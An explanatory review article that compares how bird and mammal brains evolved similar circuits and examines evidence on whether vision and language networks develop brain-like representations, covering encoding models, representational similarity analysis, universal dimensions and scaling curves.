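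*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the second *Science* paper, also covers adult brains. The team profiled about 92,000 cells from the adult chicken pallium and 142,000 from embryos, and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory types had a clear counterpart in the mouse, and so did the main excitatory types of the hippocampus. Excitatory cells elsewhere in the pallium had diverged. Most tellingly, the DVR neurons that receive sensory input from the thalamus did not best match layer 4 neurons, as Karten's hypothesis predicts, but a cell type in the mouse olfactory cortex that takes input from the olfactory bulb. Zaremba told Quanta that "you can build the same circuits from different cell types."

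Convergence also occurs within the chicken brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, the largest part of the DVR, start from different regions of the embryo, and their neurons remain mostly different until shortly before hatching. In the adult, several of their cell types are practically indistinguishable. Zaremba and colleagues found no sign that cells had migrated between the two regions. They suspect that the increase in sensory input after hatching completes the change, since the cells have similar functions in separate circuits. If so, this is a naturally occurring counterpart to the rewired ferrets, with the same limitation that both regions are in one animal and share a genome.

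In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the genetic control is shared. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that helps switch on a gene in particular types of cell. They trained separate neural networks for humans, mice and chickens to predict a cell's type from its accessible DNA. They could then give chicken DNA to a network trained only on mouse DNA. Inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells matched closely across species, but excitatory neurons matched loosely, with one chicken type resembling several mouse types.

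Some of those loose matches also appear in living tissue. Hecker and colleagues attached a fluorescent marker to chicken enhancers and put them into mouse brains. An enhancer from the nidopallium and hyperpallium was active in layers 2 and 3 of the neocortex and in the olfactory cortex. Another, from the mesopallium, was faintly active in the deep layers. Mouse neurons can therefore still use a bird's regulatory DNA, 320 million years after the two lineages separated. Hecker and colleagues conclude in the published version's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Reveals How Brain Cells Evolved Over 320 Million Years*, that the shared control programs probably date from the common ancestor and that each lineage then reused or altered them.

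### Descent or convergence

The three papers suggest that birds and mammals inherited many of the same components from a common ancestor but evolved their sensory circuits separately. The inhibitory neurons, the hippocampal cells and some of the gene control are similar because of shared ancestry. The arrangement of excitatory neurons into input, integration and output looks like convergence, at least in the DVR. Convergence is less clear in the hyperpallium, because it grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex, and Zaremba and colleagues think its input neurons share ancestry with those in layers 4 and 5.

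The argument for convergence assumes, as Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge, that circuits inherited from one ancestor should still develop in the same way. But development can change while the finished structure stays the same, and they admit that their methods cannot rule out an ancestral circuit whose development later diverged. They consider this unlikely because nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and later work failed to confirm early reports of one in fish. They also point to the cerebellum, whose circuit develops in a tightly conserved order across birds, reptiles and mammals, which suggests that when a circuit is inherited, its development is too.

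Their mathematical model adds less evidence. They grew simulated networks by adding neurons at the rates measured in chicks and mice, and found similar spontaneous activity in both. They take this as a sign that similar functional demands shaped the two circuits. But the model's neurons connect at random, so it cannot show that a three-station circuit works better than some other wiring.

Experts haven't fully settled the older dispute either. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta that Puelles was right, but Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas.

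### Where birds have layers and where they do not

Parts of the bird brain are more orderly than the earlier picture of shapeless clusters suggested. In 2020 Stacho and colleagues examined bird brains with polarised light, which reveals the direction of nerve fibres, and traced local connections. According to *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025), they found that the sensory parts of the pallium have layers and columns, with fibres crossing at right angles and the same small circuit repeated many times. This resemblance to the neocortex is much more specific than three stations in a row.

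The bird pallium has cortex-like layers and columns only in its sensory areas. The nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which does what the prefrontal cortex does in mammals, has neither, but it still handles demanding tasks. In one experiment, crows had to report whether they had seen a light so faint that they detected it only about half the time. Cells in the NCL fired according to what the crow reported, whether or not there had been a light. A later experiment found other cells there that signalled the absence of a light.

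Maldarelli and Güntürkün suggest why layers might suit the senses. Signals from the eye arrive as a two-dimensional picture. If several kinds of circuit must each analyse every point of that picture, for edges, brightness, colour and so on, then stacking them in sheets keeps everything about one point close together. Abstract decisions don't involve such a picture, so this reason for layers doesn't apply to them. The explanation is plausible for birds, but mammals have layers in the prefrontal cortex too, so something else must account for those, perhaps only the way the tissue grows.

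Clusters of neurons may also have other ways to do what layers do. In the prefrontal cortex, incoming fibres can target particular cells by ending in a particular layer. In the NCL, some dopamine-releasing fibres wrap individual neurons in dense "baskets", and *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* raises the possibility that these also serve to target particular cells.

Birds and mammals resemble each other again at the scale of the whole forebrain. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* analysed the pigeon forebrain as a network and found local groups of regions joined by a few highly connected hubs. According to Maldarelli and Güntürkün, mammals have the same kind of network, with the prefrontal cortex as a hub where birds have the NCL. Birds, though, have nothing comparable to the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of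 the mammalian neocortex, according to *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex*.

### The octopus

Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids, escape from aquariums and carry shells to use as shields. They are invertebrates, so they have no pallium, and their line separated from ours long before vertebrates existed. Tosches told Quanta that octopuses evolved intelligence completely independently. Their brains look nothing like ours, except that both are made of neurons.

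Octopuses and vertebrates did independently evolve camera-like eyes. Optics allows few ways to focus an image, so both lineages evolved the same one. If intelligence constrained the anatomy of brains as tightly as optics constrains eyes, octopus brains ought to look more like vertebrate brains than they do.

This is suggestive, but the comparison is loose. Opening a jar is much less demanding than planning as ravens do, and harder problems might have allowed fewer kinds of brain. Different anatomy also doesn't rule out similar representations. Bradley Colquitt, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Quanta that working out how octopus intelligence works might reveal whether every intelligent brain needs certain features.

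### From birds to machines

The evidence from birds supports the claim that machines will converge on the neocortex at one level of description but not at most others. The six layers did not recur in birds, and neither did most of the excitatory cell types. A route from input neurons through integrating neurons to output neurons did recur, as did a more cortex-like arrangement in the sensory areas. But almost any artificial network with a middle layer already has this circuit if it is described as coarsely as "input, integration, output", so finding it in a machine would mean very little.

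A match would be informative in the finer details, but birds and mammals themselves differ there. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* lists two such differences. Integrating neurons in birds send more extensive feedback to the input neurons, and the input neurons of the DVR connect directly to the striatum, which may help a bird choose its next movement.

Birds and mammals are also less independent than they look, so an accidental match between them is less surprising. If both inherited parts that make a feature easy to build, we learn much less from finding it in the second group than we would from finding it in an unrelated system. Both started with a thalamus that delivers sensory signals to the pallium, and with the same kinds of inhibitory neuron to control the cells there. Evolution may have produced similar circuits twice because it started with the same parts both times. Tosches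 said there are "limited degrees of freedom" in building an intelligent brain, but specified that she meant vertebrates.

Artificial neural networks inherit none of this kit. They also don't have to grow from an embryo, be fed or fit inside a skull, as the brains of birds and mammals do. Those physical limits may well explain some of the recurring structure, including the layers in sensory areas, whose suggested advantage is that they keep related circuits close together.

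## How training on natural data produces brain-like representations

Artificial networks lack the physical limits of a brain, but they can learn from the kinds of pictures and sentences that people see and read. If learning from similar data is enough to make representations alike, training on such data should bring a network's activity closer to the brain's.

### How researchers measure the match

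Researchers don't know in advance which units of a network correspond to which neurons, or whether any do. Most studies therefore use an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the network's activity.

A volunteer looks at thousands of pictures in a scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with brain activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each of which contains a great many neurons. The researcher then runs the same pictures through the network and records what its units do. With $n$ pictures, $d$ units and $m$ voxels, this produces two tables of numbers: $X$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and $Y$, with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Ridge regression looks for the weights $W$ that best turn one into the other:

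$$\min_W \; \|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the predictions miss the recorded responses. The second penalises large weights. A network can have more units than there are pictures, and without the penalty the regression could fit the noise in the recordings perfectly. The final step is to predict the responses to pictures that played no part in the fit. The correlation between the predicted and recorded responses is the encoding score:

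$$R = \mathrm{corr}(X_{\text{test}}W,\; Y_{\text{test}})$$

Suppose a network has two units, the brain has one voxel, and there are four pictures to fit.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Without a penalty, weights of 2 and 1 reproduce the voxel's responses exactly. With $\lambda = 4$, the weights shrink to 1 and 0.5. Now three new pictures produce unit activities of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2), so the predicted responses are 2, 1 and −3. If the scanner records 3, −2 and −1, the encoding score is

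$$R = \frac{2\cdot 3 + 1\cdot(-2) + (-3)\cdot(-1)}{\sqrt{14}\,\sqrt{14}} = \frac{7}{14} = 0.5$$

(Both lists average zero, which keeps the sum short.)

Even a perfect model would not score 1, because a voxel responds a little differently each time the same person sees the same picture. Researchers estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from repeated viewings or by predicting one person's brain activity from another's, then divide the model's score by it. With a ceiling of 0.8, a score of 0.5 would become about 0.63. Some papers report only the uncorrected score.

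An encoding model is a lenient test because it requires little more than the weak alignment of contravariance theory, a single linear map from one system to the other. The order of the units therefore doesn't affect the result, and their proportions have little effect. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, give the example of two networks that both detect edges. One has equal numbers of units for every angle, while most of the other's units detect a single angle. After a regression reweights the units, the two networks can look equally similar to V1.

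Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the network with the brain without such a fit. The researcher measures how different the network's activity patterns are for every pair of pictures, does the same for the brain, and correlates the two lists of differences. With the 62 pictures Storrs and colleagues used, each list has 1,891 entries. The score is high if the pairs the network encodes similarly, perhaps two faces, are also those the brain encodes similarly.

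### Eight vision models trained from scratch

Earlier comparisons mostly used ready-made networks that differed in size, training and data at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of a vision model from scratch to vary these factors separately.

DINOv3, developed at Meta, is a transformer that treats patches of a picture as tokens, so little of its design comes from the visual cortex. It learns without labels that describe the pictures. Five of the eight models, with 21 million to 7 billion adjustable weights, learned from 1.7 billion ordinary pictures, such as web photographs and street views. The other three had 300 million weights each, and each learned from 10 million images of one kind: ordinary pictures, satellite images or microscope images of cells.

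The team compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people, who each saw about 10,000 natural scenes, and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four others. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, and is good at timing activity but poor at locating it. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-weight model.

| Score | What it measures | Value after training | Share of training needed to reach half of it |
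|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | How well the model predicts voxel responses | 0.09 on average, 0.45 at the best voxel | 2% |
| Spatial | Whether deeper layers best predict regions farther from V1 | about 0.4 | 4% |
| Temporal | Whether deeper layers best predict later responses | 0.96 | 0.7% |

Training tripled the average encoding score, from 0.03 to 0.09. The average is low partly because it includes voxels far from the visual areas and because the scores are raw correlations, not corrected for noise. At the best voxel, the correlation was 0.45, so the model accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the response. Without a noise ceiling, we can't tell how much of the remaining variation is noise and how much is signal the model fails to capture.

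The spatial score is weaker evidence than it looks. Despite its name, it compares only the order of processing stages, not spatial layout. It uses straight-line distance from V1 as a stand-in for a region's place in the cortical hierarchy, which Raugel and colleagues admit is crude. When they instead used each region's position on a known gradient from sensory to association cortex, the score rose during training from −0.32 to only 0.13. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* also found only a partial ordering, using RSA. Shallow layers of vision models best matched early visual cortex, and the deepest layers best matched a region on the side of the brain, but regions along the ventral pathway matched layers at many depths.

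The temporal score is 0.96 in the paper's text but 0.84 in the caption of the figure that plots it. The preprint, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), has the same mismatch. Both versions also report 0.84, with the same significance level, for a different correlation, so the caption's value may be a copying error. With either value, early layers match early brain responses and late layers match late ones.

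This order comes from training rather than from stacking layers. Before training, the order was reversed, with the deepest layers tending to be the best predictors of fast, low-level brain responses. The spatial and temporal scores therefore both started out negative, although the temporal score was not significantly below zero.

Training also brought the model closer to some brain regions sooner than others. Early visual areas such as V1 reached half of their final encoding score first, and prefrontal areas last. Across 15 regions, the delay correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. Later regions also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88), have thicker cortex (0.77), respond more slowly (0.71) and have less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85). Raugel and colleagues therefore suggest that a model's training could be used to study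 how the human cortex matures.

That suggestion needs more evidence. All four properties tend to change together between sensory and association cortex, so the four correlations are closer to one finding than to four. The recordings also came only from adults. The model processed about 800 million images before it reached half its final encoding score. A person seeing three new things every second, sixteen hours a day, would take more than twelve years to see as many. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that the visual cortex of two-month-old babies already distinguishes object categories, so babies must either learn from far less data than the model or start with more already in place.

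Among the four smaller models trained on the full set of pictures, the average encoding score rose only slightly, from 0.096 to 0.107, as the number of weights grew about fiftyfold. Most of the gain was in higher areas, with little in V1 and V2. The 7-billion-weight model scored below all four, but the team analysed it separately, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

The comparison between kinds of image most directly tests the idea that a shared problem produces the match, since only the data changed. Training on satellite images or images of cells also raised all three scores, which suggests that very different images share some regularities. Ordinary pictures raised the scores more, in both V1 and prefrontal cortex. But the volunteers also looked at ordinary pictures, so the model trained on them may have been better at encoding the test images, as Raugel and colleagues acknowledge.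 They propose recording brain activity while people look at other kinds of image.

The strongest sign of convergence comes from seven further vision models, including convolutional networks, other transformers and models trained on pictures with captions. Their scores varied widely before training and were higher and more alike afterwards. This is roughly what we would expect from the convergence argument, in which networks begin with different inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions, and training largely overrides the differences.

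### What an untrained network already matches

Training explains only the part of the match between a network and the brain that was absent before training. Even with random weights, a network's activity varies systematically with the picture. With enough random filters, a regression can often find a combination that follows a voxel's response.

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner took this idea furthest in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared recordings from monkeys and humans with dozens of random networks that had unusually many units in each layer. Convolutional networks with certain changes to the dimensions of their layers matched the recordings almost as well as classic trained models did. Wang and Ponce write in a commentary, *Structure as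 an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (2025), that structure alone can help explain the match between brains and models.

This result complicates the claim that training produces brain-like representations, but it is not evidence for convergence either, because engineers borrowed convolution from the visual cortex. It does suggest that convolution matters a great deal, and that the wiring a brain has before it sees anything could already account for much of how it represents what it sees.

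Sufficiently complex networks with random weights predict responses well "in early, but not late, visual cortex", according to the title of a chapter in Farahat's doctoral thesis (2025). This is consistent with what the areas respond to. Local patterns drive early areas, and almost any set of small filters will partly pick them up. Late areas group objects by category, such as a sparrow with a penguin, and nothing in a random network would lead it to do the same.

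Training can even make the match with V1 worse. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network matched human V1 better on RSA than the same network trained by backpropagation, in all five random starts. The untrained network kept an advantage of 0.03 to 0.04 after controlling for how the networks normalise their activity. Networks whose accuracy at naming objects ranged from 10% (chance) to 75% could not be distinguished by their match with IT cortex. However, the correlations were very small, about 0.05 for the untrained network at V1. The trained networks had also learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, which is a poor substitute for natural vision.

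Training clearly improves the match to IT cortex when the networks are better trained and the measurement is cleaner. Storrs and colleagues compared nine convolutional networks, with 8 to 201 layers, against brain scans of 24 people. The trained networks explained 57% more of the explainable variance (the variance that isn't noise) than the untrained ones. Reweighting the networks' features to fit the brain data then improved the match by another 124%. So training on object recognition produced useful features, but not in the brain's proportions. After training and reweighting, all nine networks did equally well, and Storrs and colleagues concluded that their shared design, a deep stack of local filters, probably mattered more than their differences.

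These studies probably disagree partly because they use different measures. A regression on a very wide random network can combine a huge number of filters, so it can find brain-like mixtures that make up only a tiny part of the network's own activity. RSA without reweighting gives every feature the weight it has in the network. Kazemian and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a large role for training, which might amplify brain-like features that can already be obtained from a random network.

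*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used simulated evolution to find convolutional architectures that resembled the brain even with random weights, and that scored higher on brain similarity than trained image classifiers. But the search selected directly for brain similarity, so it can't show that learning to solve a visual task produces brain-like representations.

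### Dimensions that many networks share

If networks and brains converge because they deal with the same visual world, the features a network shares with the brain should also be the ones it shares with other networks. Features that depend on a particular architecture or task should be less brain-like. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) tested this on more than 200,000 features.

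They first broke down the activity of each network layer into principal components. A principal component is a weighted mixture of units. The first one captures as much of the variation between images as a single mixture can, the next captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. For each component $d$, they used regression to predict its values from the activity of each of $m$ other networks, and took the middle result:

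$$\text{universality}(d) = \mathrm{median}(r_{d,1},\, r_{d,2},\, \dots,\, r_{d,m})$$

Here $r_{d,j}$ is the correlation between the component's actual values and those predicted from network $j$. A universality score near 1 means that nearly every network in the set has the feature in some form. Chen and Bonner measured brain similarity in the same way, by predicting each component from fMRI recordings of eight people who had seen the same 872 pictures. An ordinary encoding model works in the opposite direction, predicting brain responses from network features.

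They did this for three sets of trained networks: 20 copies of one design with different random starts, 19 architectures trained on the same task, and nine copies of one architecture trained on different tasks, such as naming objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. Most components were specific to one network and unlike anything in the brain recordings, but a small minority were both universal and brain-like. The rank correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61 across random starts, 0.65 across architectures and 0.68 across tasks.

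Hardly any strongly brain-like features were limited to a few networks. If these features had depended on a particular architecture or training task, many of them should have been limited in this way.

Part of the correlation arises because universal components tend to capture the most variation, and such components are easier to find in any system. When Chen and Bonner controlled for a component's rank, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, still well above chance.

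Untrained networks also shared components, since natural images produce somewhat similar activity in any set of random filters. But these components were much less brain-like, and the most universal ones in the late layers mostly reflected broad brightness gradients. In trained networks, the most universal late components grouped pictures by subject, such as people, food, animals and sports. Their RSA correlation with the meaning of human-written captions was 0.37, compared with 0.05 for the universal components of untrained networks and zero for the least universal components of trained ones.

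Chen and Bonner then reduced each trained network to its ten most universal dimensions, and then to five. Each network's RSA score against the visual cortex stayed the same or rose slightly. This is good evidence that the shared dimensions account for the match. It also shows that a network could get a good RSA score by matching the brain on five broad distinctions while differing from it in thousands of finer ones.

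Whether a feature is universal depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a feature that had little to do with the brain. The networks they studied all came from mainstream computer vision and learned from natural images. In a preliminary test, networks trained on separate collections of faces, places or objects still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like.

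A follow-up, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), found the same pattern when comparing whole models. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in the IT cortex of two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements about sets of three images (0.76). The result extends the link to a second species and to behaviour.

It is less clear why these dimensions arise. They may be the most efficient way to encode natural images, just as edge filters are thought to be in V1. Or networks and brains may both recover the objects, materials and lighting that produce the images, an idea close to the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. Chen and Bonner leave both possibilities open.

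### Language models made less brain-like

Between 2019 and 2022, several teams, including Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, and Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, found that the internal activity of language models could predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same text. In 2024 Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues reported that this match appears even in models trained on an amount of language comparable to what a child encounters, so it does not depend on internet-scale training data.

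Such a correlation doesn't show whether the brain-like part of a model's activity contributes to what the model can do. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove that part and see what else was lost. They used three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with a billion weights) and fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show.

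They gave each model two jobs at once. It had to keep predicting words, and an added component had to predict brain activity from the model's last layer. During training, the weights of the added component changed so as to improve its predictions. But a "gradient reversal" step flipped the sign of the correction before it reached the language model, so the model's own weights changed in whatever way made the brain harder to predict. The combined loss was

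$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{language}} + 10\,L_{\text{brain}}$$

A control model went through the same procedure with the brain scans in shuffled order, so the procedure had no real brain information to remove. Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs in which the altered model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control but predicted words about equally well.

They then tested both models on more than 200 datasets of linguistic knowledge. For each dataset, a small classifier tried to predict a property from the model's activity, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. Overall, the less brain-like models did significantly worse. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama but weaker for GPT-2. With the Harry Potter recordings, the effect for GPT-2 fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). With the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less of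 the match, GPT-2's results were inconsistent. No single area of language, such as syntax or meaning, showed a significant loss averaged over all models and recordings.

Conversely, models trained to predict the brain better outperformed the control in every setting, with the clearest gains in syntax and meaning. They also outperformed the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings.

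Merlin and Toneva's experiment is good evidence that models and brains encode some of the same linguistic information, and that the models lose something useful without it. Their stronger conclusion, that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, seems less safe. Activity in the brain's language areas varies with the grammar and meaning of what a person reads, so a procedure that removes whatever predicts this activity will probably remove grammar and meaning too.

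It also reports a contrary result, that the altered models still predicted words about as well as the controls despite being measurably less like the brain. More than one kind of representation therefore worked for word prediction, the task language models are trained on. Some of the missing information may have survived in earlier layers, or in a form that a linear fit to the last layer could not detect.

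## How far the match with the brain goes

Among weak vision networks, those that do their tasks better also match the brain more closely, as we would expect if shared data and tasks make networks more like the brain. This pattern seems to stop among the strongest networks. Networks with the same score can also differ from the brain, and from each other, in ways the score doesn't show.

### Do better models match better?

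Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, make the broadest case that artificial neural networks converge on the organisation of the neocortex. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the photographs, and the language models processed human-written captions. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which, like RSA, compares how each system arranges the whole set of pictures and doesn't need a fitted mapping.

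Among the language models, brain similarity correlated at 0.89 with a combined score on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Among the vision models, it correlated at 0.53 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in brain similarity associated with performance, about 79% for language and 28% for vision. For the language models, a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better than a straight line.

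The figure for language is higher but harder to interpret. The people in the scanner were looking at pictures, not reading, so the recordings are poor evidence about how the brain handles language. Many of the 36 models also belong to the same few families, and models in the same family tend to score alike. Larger models have more dimensions, and when Gröger, Wen and Brbić re-examined the Platonic representation hypothesis, they found that this had inflated scores on whole-geometry measures like this one.

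Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training and found that brain similarity rose before performance did. They suggest that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they can gain higher abilities. But Raugel and colleagues also saw the match very early in training, so perhaps brain-like features are the easiest to learn. If so, they would come first whether or not later abilities depended on them.

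A correlation across hundreds of models is also a poor guide to the best few. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, looked at the top end of vision models and found that the trend reverses. They made three comparisons:

- On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that tests models against monkey recordings, the match with IT cortex improved until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The best models then explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate models matched less well.
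- In newer recordings, monkeys looked at different points in natural scenes. Of the hundreds of models tested, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT cortex about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.
- Volunteers marked the parts of a picture that they thought mattered for recognising the object, and the team compared these with the parts that most affected each network's decision. Here too the match rose with accuracy and then dropped. The more accurate networks often relied on backgrounds, and some even used watermarks.

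The third comparison uses no brain recordings, but it suggests a reason for the decline in the other two. Internet photographs contain many clues to what an object is, and a powerful network can use some that a primate would ignore.

These results are compatible with the positive correlation that Shen and colleagues found. The decline appears among the best-matching models at each level of accuracy, while a correlation across all models mostly reflects the difference between poor and decent models.

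Linsley and colleagues also looked for what made some models match IT cortex better than others. Among the less accurate models, accuracy and the amount of training data both predicted the match. Among the more accurate ones, nothing they examined did, including the number of weights, the number of layers and the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* has a similar result for 162 models, in which differences in architecture, training data, size and accuracy did not explain the emergence of the universal dimensions that go with a better match to IT cortex.

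### A curve that levels off

Linsley and colleagues compared networks that many people had built in many ways. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 vision networks themselves, so they could vary the architecture, the size and the number of training images separately. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested these networks on eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys and from fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp) in people.

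They summarised the results with a curve:

$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

$S$ is the similarity score, corrected for noise. $X$ is whatever the researchers increase, such as training images, weights or computation. $E$ is the ceiling that the score approaches as $X$ grows. $A$ sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the curve rises toward it.

The 2025 paper gives constants for computation. With $X$ in units of $10^{13}$ arithmetic operations and no $10^\lambda$ term, the fit for monkey visual cortex was

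$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\,X^{-0.16}$$

Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a second curve, $S = 1 - 1.4\,X^{-0.06}$, to behaviour, meaning how closely a network's pattern of confusions between objects matched that of primates. The two curves give these values:

| Training computation (operations) | Match with recordings | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
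| $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.47 | 0.65 |

As computation increases, the networks' score for matching the brain levels off near 0.48, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the remaining distance to 0.48, so after a few such increases there is almost nothing left to gain.

The curve for behaviour has a ceiling of 1, so in principle enough computation would produce a perfect match. But it climbs so slowly that a score of 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations, far more than anyone has used to train a model. That estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates so far beyond the range tested. Within that range, the networks' mistakes kept becoming more like those of primates after their activity had nearly stopped doing so. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*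 that two systems can produce the same outputs from very different representations, so a test of behaviour alone is not enough.

The $10^\lambda$ term allows for architectures that need a lot of training before their score changes. With $\lambda = 2$ and the other constants unchanged, the score would be about 0.22 whether $X$ was 1 or 10, and would rise noticeably only once $X$ passed 100. Transformers behave roughly like this.

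In the 2026 study, the match levelled off in all four kinds of recording. Adding training images improved it more than adding weights did. The largest models, some trained on about two billion images, were left out when the curves were fitted, but their results still followed the curves. A model trained on video and one trained on pictures with text reached about the same overall level as the rest.

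Gokce and colleagues found that the match with the brain levels off, while Linsley and colleagues found that it declines. Among the networks in the 2026 study, more accurate ones still matched the brain slightly better on average, though the gains shrank among the most accurate. The recordings may explain the difference, since the 2026 averages cover many visual areas and the decline was in IT cortex. The plateau is the safer conclusion, because it held across eight datasets with controlled training. But even a plateau counts against the idea that networks will reach the brain's representations just by getting better at their tasks.

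### Converging on one another

With little training, the architectures in the 2026 study differed a great deal in how well they matched the brain. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections inspired by the visual cortex, scored well after seeing few images, while transformers scored badly. With more training the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. Most architectures ended up with similar scores, well short of a perfect match.

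The argument from hard problems predicts that capable networks should become more like each other and, because the brain is also a capable system, more like the brain. The evidence supports the first prediction, at least for the broad dimensions that Chen and Bonner found in many networks, but not the second. If very different architectures stop improving at the same level of similarity to the brain, the limit probably comes from something they share, such as learning from still photographs, or having no body to move and no need to save energy. The choice of architecture and a shortage of ordinary training are probably not the cause.

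Gokce and colleagues go a little further and suggest that training on natural images pushes networks into a common way of representing them. Equal scores can't establish that on their own, because two networks can score the same while differing from the brain in different ways. Using fMRI recordings from eight people, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* that models with identical prediction scores could capture different parts of the activity in early visual cortex.

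Researchers can also distinguish such models by testing them on pictures that the models classify differently. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so researchers can't use them to tell which model works like a person. Kriegeskorte and others therefore use AI to design ambiguous digits that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and then ask people what they see.

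The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a similar test on neurons. Leading models had to generate images that would precisely control a neuron's firing, and the researchers then showed these images to monkeys. Models that had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity differed on this test. It is harder than ordinary prediction because a model has to predict how neurons respond to images that nobody would have photographed.

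### Predicting the network from the brain

Encoding scores measure how well a network's units predict the brain's responses, so they can't detect anything extra in the network. Suppose the neurons of IT cortex carried just two signals, one for whether an object is alive and one for its size, and a network had units for both, plus a third for the texture of the background. A regression on the network's units could predict every neuron, giving a perfect encoding score, but no combination of the neurons would predict the texture unit.

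Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, used regression to predict the activity of neurons in macaque IT cortex from network units, and the activity of the units from the neurons. Networks that scored well on the usual test explained about half the variance in the neurons. But many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons, so they must have responded to something absent from the recorded activity. Muzellec and Kar call these units "unique" and the predictable ones "common". The common units were also the ones that mattered for behaviour and generalised across species.

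A network has thousands of units, whereas electrodes sample only a small part of IT cortex. A related conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes 288 recording sites in two macaques. The missing information might have been in neurons that nobody recorded. Muzellec and Kar checked how well one monkey's neurons predict another's. *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* explains that a fully brain-like network should have the same two-way relationship with a brain that one primate's brain has with another's. Between monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. Limited sampling therefore doesn't produce a lopsided result by itself, although the samples from two monkeys are similar in size, unlike those from a monkey and a network.

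In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault argues that we should expect brains and networks to converge by default, so the interesting cases are those where they don't. He describes several gaps between them. One is the "predictive gap", since networks explain only about half the variance in high-level visual neurons and have been near that level for ten years. Another is the lopsided result, the extra dimensions in networks, which he calls the "geometry gap".

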